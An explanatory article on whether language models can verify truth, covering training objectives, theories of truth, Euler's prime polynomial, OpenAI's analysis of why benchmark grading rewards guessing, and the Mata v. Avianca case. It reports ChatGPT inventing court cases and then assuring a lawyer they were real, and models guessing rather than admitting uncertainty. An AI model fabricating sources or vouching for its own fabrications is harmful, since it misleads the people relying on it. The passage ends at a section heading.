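# Can large language models verify truth? Coherence, factuality and the gap between explaining and proving

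## What it means to verify a claim, to explain it and to prove it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and it answers a question the same way, piece by piece. People use chatbots built on these models (the best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT) to look things up, summarise documents, write code and work through mathematics. The answers are almost always fluent, but some are false, and a false answer often reads as well as a true one. Researchers call a plausible statement that is false or unsupported a hallucination.

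Whether a model can verify truth depends partly on how the model works and partly on what "verify" and "truth" mean. Philosophers and mathematicians debated those meanings long before language models existed. They asked what makes a claim true (a claim is any statement that is either true or false), when an explanation deserves belief, and what a proof adds to a persuasive argument. Their distinctions are useful here because a language model can write an explanation for a false claim as well as for a true one.

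### How a language model produces text

Developers begin with pretraining. They collect a corpus, a very large body of text, and cut it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and code that calculates with them. At each point in the corpus, the code uses the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next token would get a higher probability. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's predictions are mostly random, but later "right", "around" and "back" all come out as likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of open models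 for which every stage of development was published, reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

A single score drives all of these adjustments. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give it as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

L = average over texts x of [ −Σᵢ log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of a text, and q is the probability the model assigned to it, given the tokens before it. Each token adds a penalty, and training lowers the average penalty. The penalty is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

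The formula contains texts and predicted probabilities, but no term for whether a sentence is true. If the corpus includes the false sentence "Charles I died in his bed", the penalty on that sentence shrinks as the model assigns its words more probability, just as it would for the true sentence that he died on the scaffold. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes the same point, noting that pretraining text provides examples of fluent language without "true/false" labels. A corpus of mostly true sentences will still make many true continuations likely, which is presumably why models get so much right. Such a corpus helps least with facts that are rare and follow no pattern.

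A language model answers a question by computing a probability for each possible next token, picking a token partly at random, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The same question can therefore get different answers. Unless the model is connected to a search engine or another tool, it uses only its weights and the text so far.

Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text in the style of its corpus, and developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a common recipe. Supervised finetuning continues next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and responses, so that the model learns to follow instructions. Preference optimisation takes two responses to the same prompt and adjusts the weights to favour the one marked as preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own responses and a fixed,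 rule-based program called a verifier scores them.

Preference optimisation does not require checking whether responses are true. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took each preferred response from a model with 32 billion weights and each rejected one from a much weaker related model with 0.6 billion, reasoning that a model can learn from a clear difference in quality alone. They filtered the preferred responses by topic and for mentions of other models' identities.

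Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards checks a model's answers against something outside the model. In mathematics, the verifier compares the answer with a stored reference answer, and for code it runs tests. But the reference answer is a record that somebody compiled, and the method suits tasks where a program can recognise success. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with another language model as the judge where no rule would do. The verifier is not used after training, so a user who asks for a stranger's birthday gets whatever answer the weights make likely.

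### Truth, and stories that merely fit together

Most people understand truth through some form of the correspondence theory, on which a statement is true when it agrees with how things are. *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that we speak truly when we say of what is that it is, and to Thomas Aquinas, who called truth the "equation of thing and intellect". In the classic modern version, from G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell, a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact and false when there is none. Russell's chapter *Truth and Falsehood* (1912) gives the example of someone who believes that Charles I died in his bed. However vivid the belief and however careful the thinking behind it, it is false because the king was executed in 1649. It remains difficult to say what "corresponding" means. The same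 encyclopedia's general entry, *Truth* (2006), shows that matching the parts of a belief to the parts of a fact works well enough for a simple belief, such as that Samuel Ramey sings. Negative and general statements are harder, since it is unclear what sort of fact "nobody is singing" would match.

On the coherence theory, a statement is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of statements. *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, points out that coherence must mean more than consistency, because two statements can each be consistent with a set and still contradict each other. Defenders therefore require a stronger relation, such as entailment or mutual explanatory support. They also disagree about which set to use, for example what people believe now or what they would believe at the end of all inquiry. One motive for the theory is the idea that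 nobody can step outside all their beliefs to compare one with a fact. Its best-known difficulty is that "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with some set of statements. Coherentists reply that nobody believes that set, but the dispute continues.

We can accept that a consistent story can be false without settling any of this. Russell imagined a novelist who invents a past for the world that fits everything anyone knows but differs from the real past. A coherentist can agree that most such novels are false, since a coherentist also rejects the claim that Jane Austen was hanged. Coherence is still worth testing for, because when two statements contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. Russell himself thought coherence an important test once some truths are known. But agreement between statements shows much less than a contradiction does. In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell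 holds that beliefs must be tested against observation, and that agreement with other beliefs is not a substitute.

The distinction matters in practice for language models. Next-token training rewards text that fits the text before it, so it almost directly produces coherence, which is how well statements fit with one another. Factuality is how well statements agree with the world or with an accepted record of it, and models achieve it only to the extent that the training corpus and post-training make them do so.

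### What an explanation, a proof and a verification are judged on

An explanation is an account meant to make someone understand why or how something is so. People judge it by the understanding it gives, which is easy to mistake for the feeling of having understood. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, though it strongly influences which explanations people accept. The physician Galen must have found it gratifying to trace melancholy to black bile, and Ptolemy was sure that the lengths of day and night would make no sense unless the earth sat at the centre of the universe, but both were wrong. Trout attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and hindsight bias, and concludes that it is a valid sign of understanding only where the explanation is accurate. If that is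 right, the feeling cannot be used as evidence that an explanation is accurate.

Trout also grants that the feeling sometimes accompanies explanations that held up. In one such case, the physicist Jean Perrin wrote in 1913 that the existence of molecules was nearly certain. He was impressed that very different phenomena, measured by different methods, gave the same magnitude. There was no reason to expect a mistake in one method to turn up in the others.

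A proof is an argument in which every step follows from stated premises by accepted rules. If the premises are true and the rules valid, the conclusion must be true. A formal proof is written in a fixed symbolic language, and each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a listed rule, so a program such as Lean can check it. Mathematicians seldom write this way. *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a one-line textbook argument about groups, a basic structure in algebra, that would take about 30 lines to write formally. On the standard view, an ordinary written proof is good if someone could, with patience, expand it into a formal one. Readers can misjudge whether this is possible. In 1879 A. B. Kempe published an argument that four colours suffice for any map, and mathematicians accepted it as a proof until another mathematician,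 Heawood, found a flaw. Some proofs also explain why their result holds, but a proof can be good without doing so.

Verifying a claim means testing it against something that could show it to be false, such as looking up a date in a birth register. Rereading a paragraph to see whether it sounds right usually isn't verification, because a false paragraph can sound right too. Checking a proof line by line verifies the claim that the argument is valid.

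A check that could reject a claim is still a poor one if it goes wrong in the same circumstances as the claim. If two reference books copied a date from the same mistaken source, their agreement adds no evidence for the date. An independent check does not fail for the same reason the claim would be wrong. Perrin's methods came close to that ideal. Asking a model whether its own answer is correct seems much less promising, since the same weights produce the answer and the verdict, but how unreliable this is in practice has to be tested by experiment.

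### Forty primes and then 1681

The formula n² + n + 41 shows how explaining, proving and verifying a claim can differ. For n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 it gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61, which are all primes, whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. The eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler noted in a letter that the first 40 terms are all prime. *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited* (Heffernan, Lord and MacHale, 2024) lists all 40, up to 1601 at n = 39.

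Suppose someone claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n, and explains it as follows. The term n² + n equals n(n + 1), a product of consecutive integers, so it is even, and adding 41 makes it odd. Hence 2 never divides a value of the formula. On division by 3, the values leave remainders 2, 1, 2, and the pattern repeats, so 3 never divides one either. More generally, increasing n by a prime p changes the value by p(2n + p + 1), a multiple of p, so the remainders on division by p repeat every p steps and it is enough to check the first p values. Checking the primes from 5 to 37 this way shows that none of the twelve primes below 41 ever divides a value. The person concludes that the formula yields only primes because its values have no such divisors.

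Everything in this account except the last sentence is true. Heffernan and colleagues prove that the prime factors of the formula's values are never smaller than 41. The account is coherent, agrees with all forty cases, and may well give a reader the sense of seeing why. But at n = 40 the value is 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41 = 1681, which is not prime. Ruling out every divisor below 41 does not rule out 41 itself or any larger divisor.

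The account becomes a proof of a narrower claim once we add that a number that is not prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. So any number between 1 and 41² = 1681 with no prime factor below 41 is prime. The largest of the forty values, at n = 39, is 1601, so all forty are prime. The corrected argument also explains why the guarantee stops there, because the next value is exactly 1681.

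It leaves open why 41 works so well. The answer comes from algebraic number theory. Smith's *What is Euler's Prime Generating Polynomial?* credits Rabinovitch with a key theorem in 1912. Heffernan and colleagues report that, with q in place of 41, n² + n + q is prime for every n from 0 to q − 2 only when q is 2, 3, 5, 11, 17 or 41.

Each of the forty successful tests verified something, because each could have failed. The test at n = 7, for instance, verified that the value, 97, is prime. But no number of successful tests would establish the separate claim that the formula gives a prime for every n. A casual search might also miss the error, since the formula gives a prime for 87 of the 101 values from n = 0 to n = 100, and primes stay in the majority until n is past 2,300. Whether a check is independent depends on the kind of error in question. Running the forty tests again on a second computer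 would guard against a slip in arithmetic, but it would miss any failure beyond n = 39 because it would also stop there.

Algebra disproves the general claim without a search for counterexamples. When n = 41k, where k is any positive whole number, the value is 41(41k² + k + 1), which is never prime. Harvey Mudd College's *Formula for Primes?* states more generally that no non-constant polynomial with whole-number coefficients gives a prime at every natural number. Anyone who knew that theorem could have rejected the explanation without reading it.

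### Three questions

We can ask three questions about the account of the primes, and the same three apply when a model supplies a date, judges a rumour or announces a theorem.

1. What is the claim? "Prime for n from 0 to 39" and "prime for every n" differ by a few words, and only one of them is true.
2. What does the check compare it with? It may be the world, a stored record, a set of formal rules, another model's opinion or merely the rest of the same text.
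3. What does passing show? Forty primes in a row show that forty numbers are prime.

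## A birthday the model does not know: why plausible false answers arise

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model with about 600 billion weights, "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." They asked three times and got 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. Kalai, one of the researchers, was born in the autumn, so all three answers were wrong. Even someone who didn't know his birthday could tell that at least two were wrong, because the answers contradict each other.

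Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang open their September 2025 preprint for OpenAI with a test that asked a model for a birthday only if it knew the date. The model gave a date every time. They argue that pretraining makes such guesses likely even if every sentence in the corpus is true, and that the usual way of grading models gives developers little reason to remove them afterwards. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, keeps the argument and adds experiments.

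### Generating a text and judging a text

The argument turns the problem of generating text into one of classifying texts as valid or invalid. It starts with a finite set of plausible texts, such as birthday statements, divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The number of texts in each group is written |V| and |E|. The training text comes from a probability distribution p, and the model learns a distribution p̂. The argument assumes that p never produces an error. Real corpora do contain errors, but the assumption makes the result stronger because bad data can't then explain the model's mistakes.

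Kalai and colleagues describe a test called "Is-It-Valid", in which the task is to label each text valid or not. A fair coin toss determines where each text comes from. On heads, the text is drawn from p and is always valid. On tails, it is one of the errors, all equally likely.

Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test, because it assigns every text a probability. Label a text "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The bound is then

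err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the probability that the classifier mislabels an item in the Is-It-Valid test.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is the gap between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often the training distribution does. In symbols, δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts with p̂ above 1/|E|.

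The proof is short. The classifier can mislabel an item by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text.

Suppose the classifier accepts an error. That error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), since tails comes up half the time and there are |E| errors to pick from. The classifier accepts only responses that the model generates with probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates this error with more than twice the probability that it appears in the test. Adding up all the wrongly accepted errors, the model's error rate, err, is at least twice the probability that one of them appears in the test.

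Suppose instead it rejects valid texts. Let B be all the texts at or below the threshold. Valid texts make up half the test, so the wrongly rejected ones make up p(B)/2 of it, and doubling that gives p(B). The model generates texts in B with probability at least p(B) − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because B contains at most |V| of them and the model gives each one a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, must fall on errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

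A model that is bad at sorting true statements from false ones must therefore also write many false ones, provided the last two terms of the bound are small. The bound doesn't rule out a model that sorts well and still writes many false statements, so only experiments can show whether real models recognise facts better than they produce them.

### Putting in the numbers for birthdays

When there are questions as well as answers, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question in a fixed format has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about 0.0055.

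If a person's birthday is absent from the training data, nothing favours one date over another. In the proof, the birthday is therefore drawn at random after training has finished. No classifier can do better than chance on average, so err_iiv for these people is 1/2.

Suppose that a fifth of the questions concern such people and that the model has memorised everyone else's birthday perfectly. Then err_iiv is 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1, and the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − δ, or 0.1945 − δ. If the model gives the birthdays it has memorised and picks a random date for the others, it is wrong on 0.2 × 364/365 of the questions, or 0.1995. Its δ is zero, so the bound is 0.1945, which is nearly exact.

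A model that says "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday was missing makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound because δ is now 0.2. The training text in this example always gave a date, so the model puts a fifth of its probability on a response that never appeared there. The argument therefore depends on δ being small.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

δ measures a kind of miscalibration. Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the answers are right: a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Having δ = 0 is a much weaker condition, since it compares the model with the training text at a single threshold. A model that gave every text the same probability would pass.

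Next-token training pushes δ towards zero. Suppose we multiply the probability that a trained model gives each text above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that the total is still 1. At s = 1, the slope of the training loss from the previous section with respect to s has size exactly δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, which is plausible for a very large one.

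The preprint also provides some direct evidence by reprinting OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. So the theorem applies most clearly to base models, which have had only pretraining.

### Facts that appear once

Alan Turing found a method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, that can be used to estimate how often a base model should be asked about a fact missing from its training data. The share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 200,000 out of a million birthday statements concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the sample, then about 20% of further statements should concern people who have not appeared at all.

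Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already connected this estimate to hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The later paper extends their result to cover questions and cases where the model declines to answer. In its example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should answer at least about 20% of birthday questions falsely. The 20% is illustrative and was not measured in a real corpus.

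"About" covers some small print. The formal result is that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of them that give a birthday found in no other example. (If Einstein's birthday appears a thousand times, it counts as a thousand examples, none of them singletons.) With sr = 0.2 and a million examples, the floor is only about 8%. With a hundred million it is 18%. The proof also supplies a calibrated model that does no worse than roughly sr, so for large N the singleton rate is close to the best that a calibrated model can achieve.

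The theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. It also assumes that training data is a set of questions and answers drawn from the same distribution as users' questions. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic, though they expect more errors where it does not hold. They also report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the predicted relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

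The result is a lower bound on errors from one cause, so a low singleton rate does not guarantee few errors. Where facts recur often, as with national capitals, the bound is zero and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear many times, on publishers' pages and in other people's references, yet models have been notorious for inventing references, including court cases. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

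Counting letters is another example of a poor fit. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. The birthday argument doesn't explain V3's failure, because letter counting follows a pattern that a model can learn.

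### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several techniques have reduced hallucination considerably. They think some hallucination remains partly because of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

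Under that rule, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which always scores zero. On 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that guesses would on average score about ten points and give 3,640 false dates, and it would still outscore a model that always answers "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another language model scores responses out of ten. The scoring instructions give an unhelpful response 3 or 4 and a "fair" one with factual errors 5 or 6, so a plausible guess may still score higher than "I don't know".

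They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but its lead comes more from guessing than from knowledge. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%.

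These results show that the incentive exists, but not how much of the hallucination in released models comes from it. Measuring that would require training two otherwise identical models under different grading rules. The incentive could also act on the weights directly, as well as through developers' choice of which model to release. In reinforcement learning, a verifier that marks answers only right or wrong rewards a lucky guess but not an honest "I don't know".

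### Charging for errors

The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence below which the model should abstain.

Take t = 0.75. The penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint misprints it as 2.) If a model's answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

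q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3

The expected score is positive only when q is above 0.75. At 80% confidence, answering gains 0.2 points on average. At 70% it loses 0.2 points, and a one-in-365 guess at a birthday loses almost 3. The penalty is zero at t = 0, which makes the rule ordinary accuracy, and rises to 9 at t = 0.9.

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, used in earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE exams. The newer suggestion, from Kalai and colleagues, is to state the penalty in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric". When the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses freely does best if it is low, and a cautious model does best if it is high. A model told the penalty can in principle do well in both cases, by guessing when wrong answers are not penalised and abstaining when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues also want the main benchmarks to make this change, arguing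 that one more specialised hallucination test would have little influence alongside all the others.

One experiment applied a simple safety measure to four models to test how grading affects it. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the first answer stands, and otherwise the model abstains. The table gives the results when the questions mentioned no scoring rule. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

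| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Score with a penalty of 1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

Wrong answers fell sharply for the first three models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5, but accuracy also fell for all four. A developer would have kept the measure if they deducted a point for each error, but not if they looked only at accuracy.

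The measure tests coherence, and it works on birthdays because two independent guesses at a date match only about once in 365 tries. It is much less effective against a false answer that the model gives every time, such as a misconception common in the corpus, because both answers are then wrong for the same reason. Most of the 9% to 20% of answers that stayed wrong had passed the model's own consistency check.

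When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the measure again helped all four models. Kalai and colleagues report that it also helps when the stated penalty is zero, but in that test the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the result gives little evidence about abstention. Stating the rule was not enough on its own. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the measure scored below zero, and a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people who use chatbots rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well when told the stakes may still misjudge them in ordinary use.

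### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several writers, including Xu and colleagues in 2024, have argued that language models will always hallucinate. OpenAI replies that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the theorems behind the first depend on conditions that an abstaining model does not have to meet.

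Kalai and Vempala point out that a model that gives every text some positive probability will eventually produce a false one. This version of the claim is weak because that could happen only once in a trillion answers, so they set out to bound the rate.

Their bound assumes a calibrated model, error-free training data and "arbitrary" facts, which nobody could infer from that data. It leaves out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) restates the result with its further conditions that facts are sparse among plausible statements and that no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. Under those conditions, the hallucination rate is roughly the probability of facts missing from the corpus. The bound is uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

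The 2025 theorem allows "I don't know" as a valid response. It still implies that a calibrated base model will give false answers, because such a model abstains only about as often as its training text does. If the training text gives a birthday for most people it mentions, the model will usually give one too, even for a person it has not seen.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses a different setting, in which a "language" is a set of valid texts and a learner sees a stream of examples from one such set without being told which. OpenAI's preprint summarises this line of work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid texts or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. A model can avoid invalid texts by leaving out many valid ones.

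A model can avoid the errors described in each of these results by abstaining. The preprint gives the example of a program that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the sense of δ, because "I don't know" appears far more often in its output than in ordinary text. A model can even avoid errors on questions that no feasible computation could answer, such as the content of an encrypted message without the key, by abstaining.

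The example shows that false answers are not strictly inevitable, but it is less reassuring about useful models because its designers decided in advance which questions it could answer. A general assistant has to estimate whether its answer to each new question is likely to be right, and the theorems do not establish how well it can do that. Size alone may not help. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how reliable its answer would be. Search does not solve the problem either, since a search can find nothing and right-or-wrong grading would still reward a guess.

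### Measuring how often models decline

The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) records this. It is a set of factual questions introduced for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The benchmark has three measures.

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly.
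- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which includes partial answers and refusals. It tells us how often a model gave a wrong answer when it did not have the right one.
- The net score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores abstentions, on a scale from −100 to 100. This is the t/(1 − t) rule with t = 0.5.

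A low hallucination rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it. A model that declines every question scores zero on both, and very small models have sometimes had some of the lowest hallucination rates.

At launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Out of 100 questions, then, Grok 4 got about 39 right and 39 wrong, and GPT-5 got about 39 right and 49 wrong. Only three leading models had a net score above zero.

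Models have since improved a great deal. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis recorded 65% accuracy and a net score of 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That implies about 22 wrong answers in 100, so the model still gave a wrong answer instead of declining on about 63% of the questions it failed to get right. Most of the gain over Grok 4 came from more correct answers, and very little came from declining more often.

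In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, so earlier scores are not comparable with current ones. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, so the hallucination rate is a little over half of the 21 questions it did not answer correctly.

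Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, has a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). Its accuracy cannot be much above 66%, or its net score would have displaced one of the three Fable 5.2 entries at the top of the ranking. With accuracy between 45% and about 66%, it gives only one or two wrong answers per 100 questions. This is evidence that a model with broad knowledge can decline most of the questions it would get wrong, and much better evidence than the calculator and database.

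Which model is more reliable depends on how heavily errors are penalised. At a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 is ahead. At a penalty of 3, which corresponds to t = 0.75, it would score about 79 − 36 = 43, and Carbon would score between 38 and 62, depending on its exact accuracy. At a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would fall to about −29, while Carbon would stay above 20. Either model might answer differently if the prompt stated these penalties, and an open rubric would test whether they do.

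Some of the change Kalai and colleagues asked for has begun. Artificial Analysis now gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its main ranking of models, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. It also lets models decline to answer the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know".

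## Mata v. Avianca: invented court cases and the checking of citations

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers replied that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Their brief of 1 March 2023 cited court decisions in support, including six that ChatGPT had made up.

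ChatGPT's invented cases were more detailed than DeepSeek-V3's four-digit guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday. They had case names, courts, dates, and volume and page numbers. A reader could have looked up any of these details, but they seem to have made the lawyer who used the cases less likely to check them. He later told the court that the captions, judges' names and detailed facts had "sounded authentic".

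The federal judge reconstructed the events from affidavits, chat logs and a hearing (P. Kevin Castel, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, 2023). Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and thought it was "like a super search engine". His first prompt told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. The reply contained general statements but no cases, so he asked for some with prompts such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases". ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts but never a full opinion, and Schwartz quoted from those.

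Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had not read any of the cases. He testified that he had reviewed the draft for style and was "basically looking for a flow", which a language model's text almost always has.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they did find did not support the points they were cited for. The court's own search also failed, and in April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz wrote an affidavit, which LoDuca signed, attaching excerpts of all but one of the cases. The longest account in Castel's later order concerns *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. That court's clerk confirmed that it had issued no such decision.

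Castel called the legal analysis in "Varghese" gibberish. The decision begins as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight to New York. His bankruptcy changes legal type without explanation. Another invented decision, "Petersen", cites itself as a precedent. A close reader could have seen that something was wrong with these texts without checking a database.

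### "Is Varghese a real case"

At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT that question, and also whether the other cases were fake. It replied that the cases were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two best-known commercial legal databases.

Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked. In May 2023 he submitted screenshots of the exchange to show that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable, which suggested that he had asked before filing. In June he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions in May, and that the reply confirmed what he already suspected. Castel treated the change in his account as evidence of bad faith.

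On 22 June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help. He faulted the lawyers for failing to check what they filed and, above all, for standing by the cases after their opponent and the court had questioned whether the cases existed.

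ChatGPT's confirmation that "Varghese" was real was not an independent check, because the same model weights had produced the case. The conversation also already contained a confident description of the decision, which made "yes, it is real" a likely continuation. Asking in a new conversation would have removed the influence of the earlier text, but the same weights would still have produced the answer.

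A little arithmetic shows why the source of a "yes" matters. Suppose that half the cases on a list are real. A chatbot confirms 95% of the real ones and 90% of the invented ones. After it confirms a case, the chance that the case is real is

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45) ≈ 51%

which is hardly better than before. Now suppose that a database contains 95% of the real cases and wrongly matches 1% of the invented ones. After a match, the chance is

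0.475 / (0.475 + 0.005) ≈ 99%

These rates are made up for illustration. The two checks accept real cases equally often and differ only in how often they accept fake ones.

Schwartz did run the better kind of check. He testified that he had looked up "Varghese" and could not find it. He then reasoned that the case might be unpublished, appealed or difficult to access. In the example above, about 5% of the cases missing from the database would be real, so such excuses are sometimes correct. They were weak here because the citation was to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, a published series, and that page belongs to a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*.

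### A ladder of checks

"Varghese" itself cites other decisions, which Castel also looked up. Some were invented, and others were real but misused. These examples help to separate four questions that people often treat as one when they ask whether a citation is good.

1. **Does the source exist?** "Varghese" cites *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.* There is no such decision, and another case occupies the page given for it.
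2. **Does it contain the quotation?** *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* is a real Supreme Court decision from 1999, and the citation is correct. The words that "Varghese" quotes from it are not there.
3. **Does it support the claim?** *In re Rimstat* is also real and correctly cited, but it concerns penalties for misconduct by lawyers. "Varghese" uses it for a point about bankruptcy, which it doesn't discuss.
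4. **Is the source itself right?** Castel mentions a lawyer who in 1993 relied on a single decision without telling the court that a higher court had vacated it. The decision existed and may have supported the argument perfectly well, but it no longer had any force.

A citation that passes one check can still fail a later one, and the later checks usually take more work. The brief in *Mata* cited some real decisions, but Castel found that only one of them fully supported the point at issue and that another did so in part. If a program had deleted every invented case before filing, Mata's argument would still have had almost no support.

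Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, about a 2024 study of commercial legal research tools, calls an answer "misgrounded" when it describes the law correctly but cites a source that does not support it. Stanford HAI thinks such answers may be more harmful than invented cases, which seems right at least for readers who only check that the cited source exists. A claim and its citation can fail separately, since a false claim can also accurately cite a source that is wrong.

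### What a database lookup can settle

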